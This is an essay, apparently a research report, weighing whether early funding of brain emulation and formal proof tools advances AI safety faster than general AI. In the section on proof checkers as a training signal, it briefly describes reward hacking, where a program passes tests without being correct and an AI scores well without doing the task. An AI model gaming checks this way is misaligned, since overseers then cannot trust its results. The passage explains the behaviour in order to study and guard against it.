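| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

Binder's own very optimistic figure is about six months, so he must expect the steps to overlap a little. That figure also assumes around $10 billion of equipment and no failures. He thinks more than a year is more realistic, and the essay's summary gives several years. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys, which would add time.

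Functionalisation takes longest because researchers would need to learn the rules for how neurons change over hours and days. Binder suspects that an emulation would be quite sensitive to errors in these rules. Changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how a person thinks, even though people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak.

The direct way to learn the rules is to grow neurons from stem cells in small wells, stimulate them, wait, and then preserve them and measure their molecules. The measurement destroys the cells, so each well provides data for only one point in time, and measuring neurons' state after an hour and after a day takes two wells. The neurons take one to three months to mature. One batch to work out the rules and another to check them would take three to six months, and three or four batches would take six to 12 months.

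Nobody knows how many measurements this would require. Classical rules for one type of synapse came from around 100 recordings, and detailed models of single signalling pathways took 1,000 to 10,000 measurements, but nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron. If there are 1,000 types and each needs 1,000 measurements, the total is a million, which would cost about $100 million by the essay's estimate. If each type also behaves differently in 100 combinations of chemical surroundings and neighbouring cells, the total is 100 million measurements, and the estimated cost is $5–10 billion.

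AI might instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse. This would currently cost $20,000 to $2 million per simulated measurement, compared with $30–100 for a real one, though a simulation gives the whole history instead of one moment. Better algorithms could make simulation much cheaper, but no comparable improvement would shorten the months that neurons need to mature. Researchers would probably still need one real batch to check the results.

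### From the field's months to the investor's share

Binder thinks functionalisation needs AI close to general AI, so researchers can't do it in advance, even with early spending. Other preparations, such as building microscopes, could happen during functionalisation and so wouldn't delay the result. He also expects later AI to supersede most of what researchers work out beforehand.

His calculation starts with the number of months that all emulation research before general AI would save afterwards. He multiplies this by the investment's share of the spending. If the whole field saves *F* months, the investment is *I* and everyone else spends *S*, the gain is:

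Δ = F × I/(I + S)

If general AI arrives in three years, Binder expects everyone else to have spent $100 million by then, so an additional $100 million investment would be half the total. He thinks the whole field would save half a month, so the additional investment would save a quarter of a month.

| General AI arrives in | Others' spending | Share of a $100 million investment | Months saved by the whole field | Months gained by the investment |
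|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | About 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | About 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | About 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The estimate hardly changes with the time left before general AI arrives, because two effects roughly cancel. With more time, the field produces more work that is still useful afterward, but other people also spend more, so the investor's share of the credit is smaller. If general AI arrives in ten years rather than five, for instance, the months saved double and the investor's share halves.

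Binder counts these months from the arrival of general AI, so his estimate is of differential acceleration, for which few other sources give figures. (He separately estimates that the same money would bring general AI forward by about a day.) But the column of months saved by the field, on which everything else depends, is his judgement. He gives reasons why the numbers should be small, but no calculation that produces half a month or three months.

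The formula also applies the field's average return to every dollar. If the months saved grew with the square root of spending, the last $100 million of $700 million would save 0.15 months instead of 0.3. The final grant to a project that is useless until complete could save more than the average, because it would make all the earlier spending useful.

The calculation may understate the importance of microscopes. Scanning a human brain in three months instead of a year would raise the number of microscopes needed from 16,000 to about 64,000. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. Binder expects the supply of cameras, lasers and precision stages to limit production, but thinks it could expand quickly. If suppliers needed two years, the microscopes would determine when emulation arrives, and early funding for a standard design and extra suppliers could save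 months. Buying the microscopes would help much less, since $100 million would buy parts for only 1,000 to 2,000 of them.

### What a few days are worth during a pause

Binder expects emulations to be so expensive that he doubts they would matter unless governments had paused further AI development. A human emulation that can learn might need 3.5 petabytes of memory, which would fill about 44,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Removing weak synapses would reduce this, and his central estimate is 20,000 chips, at about $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, an hour of the emulated person's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. AI would be cheaper than either. People would therefore use emulations only if they needed a particular trusted person and could not rely on AI.

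During a pause, arriving a little earlier matters only if the pause would have collapsed in the meantime. Suppose it collapses at a constant rate of *h* per month, so that its chance of lasting *t* months is e^(−ht). Emulation is ready after *T* months with the investment and after *T* + Δ months without it. The chance that the pause ends between those two dates is:

V = e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T+Δ)) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

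The approximation slightly overstates the chance. To find the most favourable collapse rate, we differentiate it with respect to *h*, which gives Δe^(−hT)(1 − hT). This is zero when h = 1/T, in other words when the average pause lasts exactly as long as emulation takes. Putting that rate back into the approximation gives an upper limit:

V ≤ Δ/(eT)

For Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, the limit is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent. If emulation takes three years instead of one, the limit falls to 0.3 per cent.

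| Average length of the pause | Extra chance that emulation arrives in time |
|---|---|
| 100 months | 0.27% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 4 months | 0.36% |
| 2 months | 0.03% |

A very stable pause would probably last until emulation was ready anyway, and a very unstable one would collapse before then either way. Binder uses 0.3 per cent because the pause is unlikely to have the ideal length.

Exactly how the risk is spread over time doesn't matter much. Suppose a treaty ends on a fixed date, and emulation is equally likely to become ready at any point in the two-year window around that date. Gaining 0.3 months then adds 0.3/24, or 1.25 percentage points, to the chance that emulation is ready before the treaty ends.

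A more serious weakness is that the formula treats the collapse of the pause as independent of progress on emulation. Governments might maintain a pause for longer if a safer alternative looked six months away rather than three years away. David Dalrymple made a similar argument when he planned ARIA's programme, hoping that better prospects for provable safety would make cooperation rational. Early emulation research could then be valuable by prolonging the pause, even if it saved only a few days of work.

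### When the conclusion changes

Binder allows a 10 per cent chance that emulations of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nothing cheaper could. Given that, he allows a 10 per cent chance of a lasting pause, which makes 1 per cent for both. He assumes that having emulations before the pause collapses would then reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which he considers generous. The benefit of $100 million is therefore:

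0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

That is a risk reduction of three in a million. Binder expresses it as 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

He doesn't say what score would justify a grant, but he treats 0.3 as too low and 1.5 as possibly high enough. The next table therefore uses an illustrative threshold of 1, which a $100 million investment would reach by gaining about a month, and changes one assumption at a time.

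| Changed assumption | Score for $100 million |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| The pause has the most favourable collapse rate | 0.9 |
| General AI arrives in five years and the field saves three months instead of one | 0.9 |
| The chance of a pause in which emulations help is 5 per cent instead of 1 | 1.5 |
| The investment earns half the field's average return | 0.15 |
| Emulations reduce the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 10 | 0.03 |

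Together, these changes move the score by a factor of 50, though none of them is extreme. The chance of a suitable pause matters at least as much as the number of months and is no better supported by evidence.

Binder's score of 1.5 is for a much smaller investment of $10 million, which he estimates would gain 0.15 months. His own formula gives at most 0.05 months and a score below 0.5. The suggestion that a small grant might be worthwhile therefore depends on a separate judgement that the first few million dollars have far more effect than the rest.

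The number of months gained depends on how much early work remains useful. If general AI arrives in five years and everything the field has done by then remains useful, that work might replace three, six or 12 months of later work. The table shows the gain from $100 million, which is 29 per cent of total spending, for different shares of early work remaining useful.

| Later work replaced if everything survives | 10% survives | 30% survives | 50% survives |
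|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.1 months | 0.3 months | 0.4 months |
| 6 months | 0.2 months | 0.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 12 months | 0.3 months | 1.0 months | 1.7 months |

If early work could replace at most three months, the investment would gain less than a month even if all of that work survived. If it could replace six months, about 58 per cent would have to survive to gain a month. If it could replace a year, 30 per cent would be enough.

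The essay's cost estimates suggest one way to gain time. If a million measurements are enough to learn how neurons change, $100 million would pay for all of them before general AI arrives. AI could then start with the data already collected, saving the time needed to measure the first batch of cells, perhaps two months. Nearly all of that gain would be due to the investor, because almost nobody else is doing this work. With an even chance that the data are the right ones, the expected gain would be one month. Binder's figure of 0.3 months would correspond to a 15 per cent chance.

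We have good reasons to doubt that the chance is as high as 50 per cent. The rules may require 100 times as many measurements, and a better AI system would choose more informative experiments. The early data might also leave out a molecule that later proves essential. Nobody has run even a small version of this experiment, so we have little basis for choosing between 15 and 50 per cent.

Claude, the AI model that helped Binder with the numbers, wrote most of the appendices. This should lower confidence in the costs of cells, microscopes and simulations, which come largely from the appendices. The most important inputs, the months saved and the chance of a pause, are in the main text, and Binder describes the ideas as his own. An expert check of the appendices would not make those two inputs less uncertain.

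### The case for starting with a fly or a fish

Maximilian Schons makes a more hopeful case for early spending, arguing that data is the main barrier to emulation. According to Asimov Press, a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, more than enough for the roundworm's 300. Researchers still can't emulate the worm well because they lack the recordings and wiring data needed to set each neuron's parameters. Funders could pay now for some of the experiments that would collect this data.

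Schons would spend about $100 million on a production line that records and scans the brains of several adult insects or young fish. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could be ready in three to eight years. His later dates depend on success at that stage.

| Emulation | Schons's optimistic date | Initial cost | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | Three to eight years | About $100 million | Not given |
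| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years |

He adds that the mouse and human costs could easily be ten times higher. With the longest delay, human emulation would arrive in the late 2090s.

Some evidence suggests that the first stage is within reach. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built a model of the fruit fly's brain from its wiring diagram. When they sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread, the results matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. But most of the simulated brain was inactive, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

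The step from fish to mouse is much harder. Recording every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would produce 14 billion data points a second. Current optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which produces 700 times fewer. Schons doesn't expect complete recordings of mammalian brains in the near term. Researchers would instead have to infer activity from the structure and molecules of dead tissue, a method he calls speculative but surprisingly underexplored.

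A small-brain programme could test this method. Researchers would record a living fish's brain activity, map its brain with different molecular markers, and see whether a model built only from the map predicts the recorded activity. If the model failed without a certain marker, they would know to include it before scanning a mouse. This would reduce Binder's main worry about early brain maps, which is that they may lack the right molecular information. If the experiment gave an even chance of avoiding one failed two-month test on mice, the expected gain would be one month, over three times his estimate for $100 million.

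The programme would have to finish before general AI arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working on brain emulation worldwide, and Binder thinks such a small field would need years to hire staff and build laboratories. He expects almost no useful effect if general AI is less than five years away. A fish programme that took eight years would finish too late if general AI arrived in five, though its early datasets might still help.

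Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Binder largely accepts Schons's dates, though their conclusions differ. Binder believes that Schons has in mind a generic brain that can't learn, which would be of little use for copying a trusted person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will combine data from many brains. But he lists the ability of connections to change among the things that any viable emulation must include, so he doesn't intend to leave learning out.

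Schons's costs are hard to reconcile with Binder's last row, in which the field spends $3 billion over 20 years and saves only three months. If a convincing mouse emulation costs $1 billion, the field could afford one and would probably finish the mouse tests and much of the functionalisation in advance. Those steps take five to 16 months in Binder's own schedule. If the field saved ten months instead of three, the gain from one $100 million investment would rise only from 0.1 to 0.3 months, because other people would have paid for nearly all of the work. So Binder may be too pessimistic about the field but roughly right about a single investor.

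#### Replies and earlier proposals

Binder's essay seems to have attracted very little published criticism. Seth Herd, commenting on LessWrong, called it correct and important and regretted that almost nobody was reading it. The more hopeful proposals are older. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about an emulation plan by Dalrymple, known online as davidad. The participants included Anders Sandberg, who wrote a 2008 roadmap for emulation with Nick Bostrom. The organiser considered the plan "huge if true" but found that few people knew about it.

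Schons took up emulation mainly in the hope of making AI share human values, but he now doubts this will work because AI is developing so fast. In Asimov Press he puts more weight on scientific benefits, such as testing ideas about mental illness on a model before trying them in animals or people. These benefits don't require emulation to arrive by a particular date.

Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starts from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that general AI will come "this decade or bust". If it doesn't, emulation might have much longer to catch up, and Binder's calculation, which assumes that general AI comes first, would no longer apply.

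A crude estimate for that case assumes that every dollar saves the same amount of time. If human emulation would otherwise take 22 years and $30 billion, $100 million is 1/300 of the total and would save about 0.9 months. An early grant could save much more time if it paid for the step that everyone else was waiting for. For example, if nobody would fund a mouse emulation until someone had emulated a fish, emulating the fish a year earlier could bring the mouse emulation forward by nearly a year.

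## Whether the same spending also speeds up general AI

Hastening protective research improves the order of events only if dangerous general AI is hastened by less. Suppose that without any investment, general AI would become dangerous in month 10 and AI could help with verification from month 12. An investment makes that help available six months earlier, but some of the spending also speeds up general AI.

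| | AI help with verification | Dangerous general AI | Position of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | Month 12 | Month 10 | Two months late |
| General AI comes two months earlier | Month 6 | Month 8 | Two months ahead |
| General AI comes six months earlier | Month 6 | Month 4 | Two months late |

If the spending brings verification forward by six months but also brings general AI forward by two, the net gain is four months, which is enough in this example for verification to arrive first. If general AI also comes six months earlier, verification is as far behind it as before.

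The net gain of four months doesn't account for everyone else preparing for general AI, who would have two months less to prepare. Suppose governments need nine months to agree a treaty on AI. With the investment, they would finish a month after the danger begins instead of a month before.

Forethought therefore compares the benefit of having an application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if general AI came later. Let *V* be the value of having verification help a month earlier, and *W* the value of an extra month before general AI. The investment that brings verification help six months earlier but general AI two months earlier is worthwhile if 6*V* is greater than 2*W*, which means *V* must be more than a third of *W*. Forethought doesn't estimate either value, but it expects the comparison to favour applications more over time, because going without them does more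 harm as AI drives more of what matters in the world.

Forethought expects applications far from AI research to have only small, indirect effects on when general AI arrives. Excitement about these applications may attract investment to AI, but they also draw talented people away from other AI work. Proof-writing could affect the timing more directly, through the training of general-purpose models.

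### Proof checkers as a training signal

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's attempts. *Goedel-Prover* (2025), which presents an open prover, points out that reasoning in ordinary language is harder to improve because machines can't easily check it. A model asked to add up the first 100 odd numbers might reach 10,000 by a sound argument, or by noticing that the first few totals are square numbers and guessing. Grading only the final answer would reward both methods, whereas grading with the Lean proof checker rewards a proof only if every step follows.

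Programs can also pass tests without being correct. If a program should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests are (3, 5) and (2, 7), a program that always returns the second number passes. But it could not be proved correct for every pair. In his 2025 interview with ARIA, David Dalrymple said that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI system to "reward hack", meaning to score well without doing the task.

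He welcomed the prospect of AI companies training on ARIA's tools, and thought that examples such as verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol could be invaluable to them. He called the arrangement a "win-win" because better models would also make the tools more useful. The tools would benefit, but whether safety research would also advance ahead of general AI depends on how much the training improves abilities other than formal proof, which the interview doesn't address.

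Some donated money already pays for training models. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which presents a prover for Lean, acknowledges support from the AI for Math Fund. Open projects can also become training material without any donor intending it. Khaitan (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, collected 4,076 examples from 832 Lean projects of how Lean versions of research mathematics depart from their sources, for instance by changing a definition or adding a lemma. Training a model on tasks from some projects raised the share of complete proofs it could write in others from 11 to 20 per cent, and the share of its formal statements that fully agreed with the project's own from 30 to 39 per cent. A funder of verification would want these gains in writing Lean, but we can't tell from them whether the model also became better at anything else.

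### Whether the skill carries over

The closest evidence comes from *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which trained three small models on 7,500 mathematics problems without showing them the answers. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and the most common answer became the candidate. A separate system then translated the candidate into Lean and tried to prove it correct. If the proof succeeded, the solutions with that answer received a reward. If it failed, the training slightly penalised the candidate and gave some credit to the more popular of the other answers.

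The researchers then tested the models on other subjects as well as mathematics. The table gives percentage scores for the largest model, which has about 7 billion parameters. The average covers nine tests, five of them in mathematics.

| Training | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions | General knowledge and reasoning | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 40.6 | 44.0 | 29.5 |
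| Reward for the most common answer, no Lean | 18.4 | 42.7 | 43.8 | 41.4 |
| Reward from an answer key | 12.8 | 41.5 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
| Reward checked in Lean | 14.7 | 41.5 | 50.0 | 43.9 |

Training on mathematics with rewards from Lean clearly improved some other abilities. However, rewards from an answer key produced the same average score in the largest model, and the two methods were within half a point of each other in the smaller ones. Rewarding the most common answer, without checking it, produced 76 to 83 per cent of the improvement in the average, depending on the model. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on mathematics, which AI companies can do without Lean. In the largest model, Lean scored about five points higher than the answer key on general knowledge and reasoning, but it had no consistent advantage in the smaller ones.

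The coding scores are also a poor measure of better reasoning. In one variant, Chen and colleagues rewarded a randomly chosen answer whenever Lean could not verify the candidate. The largest model then got worse at mathematics but scored 22 per cent on the same coding test, well above its score with the more careful method. Some of the coding improvement may have come just from learning to present answers in the expected form.

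The models in this experiment solved problems in ordinary language, and other software did the formal work in Lean. The results suggest that Lean can stand in for an answer key when none exists, which could matter for new research problems. They don't show that learning to write formal proofs makes a model better at science or planning.

The Lean system also accepted wrong answers more often here than the theory suggests. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 per cent were right, compared with 75.9 per cent of those accepted by an AI model acting as judge. The errors came mainly from the translation into Lean (autoformalisation). Better autoformalisation would therefore help people who verify software and give AI companies a more reliable training signal, and a funder can't easily pay for one benefit without the other.

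*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that tests in ordinary language and tests in a proof assistant measure different things, and that comparisons between generations of models must allow for changes in data, tools and computing. The survey discusses skill that might carry over into formal proof, but the same caution applies to whether training in formal proof improves other skills. A company may release a model that is better at both Lean and biology, even though the Lean training may have contributed nothing to the improvement in biology.

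A direct test would give three copies of one model the same amount of training, one on formal proofs, one on ordinary mathematics with an answer key, and one on programming with tests, and then compare them on subjects that none of the training covered. If all three gained five points in biology, formal proof would have no special effect on general ability. If only the copy trained on proofs gained, funders of open formal libraries would have much more reason to worry about speeding up general AI.

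Companies have other ways to improve mathematical reasoning too. *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports large gains from training on proofs written in ordinary language, with each proof's main technique labelled. AlphaProof's developers had generated their own formal statements before the recent grants began. So an extra library funded by a donor probably speeds up general AI very little.

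The evidence weakly favours a net gain from early spending on formal proof, if that spending brings software verification forward. This evidence comes from small models and an indirect experiment, and the largest AI companies don't publish how formal training affects their models. The case is weaker for the parts of provable safety that faster proofs barely help. If a new set of proof tasks doesn't bring guarantees about chatbots any closer, speeding up general AI by even one day is a loss for that part of the agenda.

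Funders can reduce the risk of speeding up general AI by choosing what to pay for. A large collection of difficult, automatically scored tasks is close to what an AI company would order to train a general model. Tests of how real sensors fail, or courses for regulators who must audit specifications, would be much less useful for that purpose.

### Partial emulations and AI design

Emulation research raises a similar worry, that AI companies could use early results long before anyone emulates a whole brain. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay that calls emulation research net harmful, researchers will learn to copy one brain mechanism after another, including some that make brains intelligent, before they have a working human emulation. AI companies are well equipped to use these mechanisms, while most of the safety benefit comes only when the emulation is almost complete.

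Suppose a team can accurately emulate a mouse's cortex, the part of the brain that does much of its learning, and plans to emulate monkeys and then people. Another group could copy the method, build a much larger version of the mouse cortex and train it on ordinary AI tasks. The result might be a very capable AI with nothing like human values, which the original team never intended to build.

Using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation could make this worse. If researchers don't know how a connection changes over an hour, they can train a substitute until the whole model performs well. A substitute that performs well is easier to find than one that works the way a human brain does. The essay describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually becomes less human as its non-human learning rules take effect.

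Secrecy would help only if a single project could keep its methods private until it had emulated a human brain, which is implausible according to the essay. Others would also be willing to use any methods that leaked. The essay describes a company called Flourish, with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist wants to collect data that could reveal the brain's "core algorithm".

One commenter, who has promoted connectomics on safety grounds since 2023, agrees that emulation research is probably harmful by default but makes an exception for connectomes, which are maps of a brain's wiring. The commenter argues that AI designers would mainly want to know how the cortex learns. A connectome records a brain at one moment, not as it learns, and neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. The commenter expects connectomes to be more useful for studying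 innate drives such as compassion, which might help people design AI with good motives. These drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise about ten groups a year, a pace at which the work would take centuries.

The essay gives this exception only a little weight. A published connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build, and funders have a poor record of predicting which safety projects will advance AI. The disagreement is partly about how much risk to accept, but both sides think the brain's learning rules, which functionalisation needs most, are more dangerous to uncover than its wiring.

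### The one-day estimate

Damon Binder's appendix, on the other hand, estimates that $100 million for emulation would bring general AI forward by only about a day. Let *p* be neuroscience's share of AI progress, *I* the investment and *N* annual spending on neuroscience that is relevant to AI. Over *T* years, neuroscience contributes *pT* years of progress, and the investment is *I*/(*NT*) of the spending. Multiplying the two gives the acceleration in years:

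b = pT × I/(NT) = pI/N

The time until general AI cancels out. (The appendix labels its results "per year of AI timeline", but by this derivation they are totals.)

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of annual relevant spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| General AI comes earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

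Binder supports the low share with a list of 20 important ideas in AI. Neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, both before 1990, and weakly influenced five. It had no meaningful influence on the other 13, which include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His most likely value for the share is zero, but his average is 3 per cent because he allows for a small chance of a large effect. He also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years. The expected gain is one year in ten, which gives his high value of 10 per cent.

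The spending figure matters less. The appendix puts annual spending on relevant neuroscience at $1–2 billion in one place and $2–4 billion in another, but the difference changes the result by only a factor of two.

A more serious problem is that the historical share comes from a period when nobody was close to emulating a brain. The net-harm essay attributes the lack of influence to neuroscientists not yet having learned much that AI researchers could use. If that is right, we can infer little from the list about what would happen once emulation research began to succeed.

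Binder's formula also treats a dollar spent on emulation like the average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. That seems reasonable for microscopes but doubtful for a $100 million experiment on how neurons change. If that experiment had a 2 per cent chance of revealing a learning method that brought general AI forward by a year, the expected acceleration would be about seven days, more than nine times Binder's central estimate.

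We shouldn't subtract the lost time, whether one day or seven, from the eight or nine days that Binder expects $100 million to gain for emulation, because he already counts that gain from the arrival of general AI. The loss instead leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

That day may still cost more than the investment is worth. Binder's estimate of the benefit is a reduction in existential risk of three in a million. The central acceleration is 0.0021 years, so the two balance if an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk by:

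0.000003/0.0021 ≈ 0.0014

The investment's benefit and harm are equal if a year of preparation would reduce the risk by about 0.14 percentage points. If a year would reduce it by a full percentage point, the day lost to faster AI progress would do seven times as much harm as the investment does good. Binder calls the acceleration "essentially negligible", but his estimate of the benefit is so small that this is true only if extra time would hardly help.

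The evidence therefore leans slightly towards the spending bringing emulation a little closer relative to general AI, but also slightly against spending the money for that reason. Both judgements are very weak because they rely on Binder's guesses about neuroscience's influence and on a forum argument that can't yet be tested against a successful emulation. Wiring maps look safer than research on learning rules, but on their own they also do less to bring a working emulation closer.
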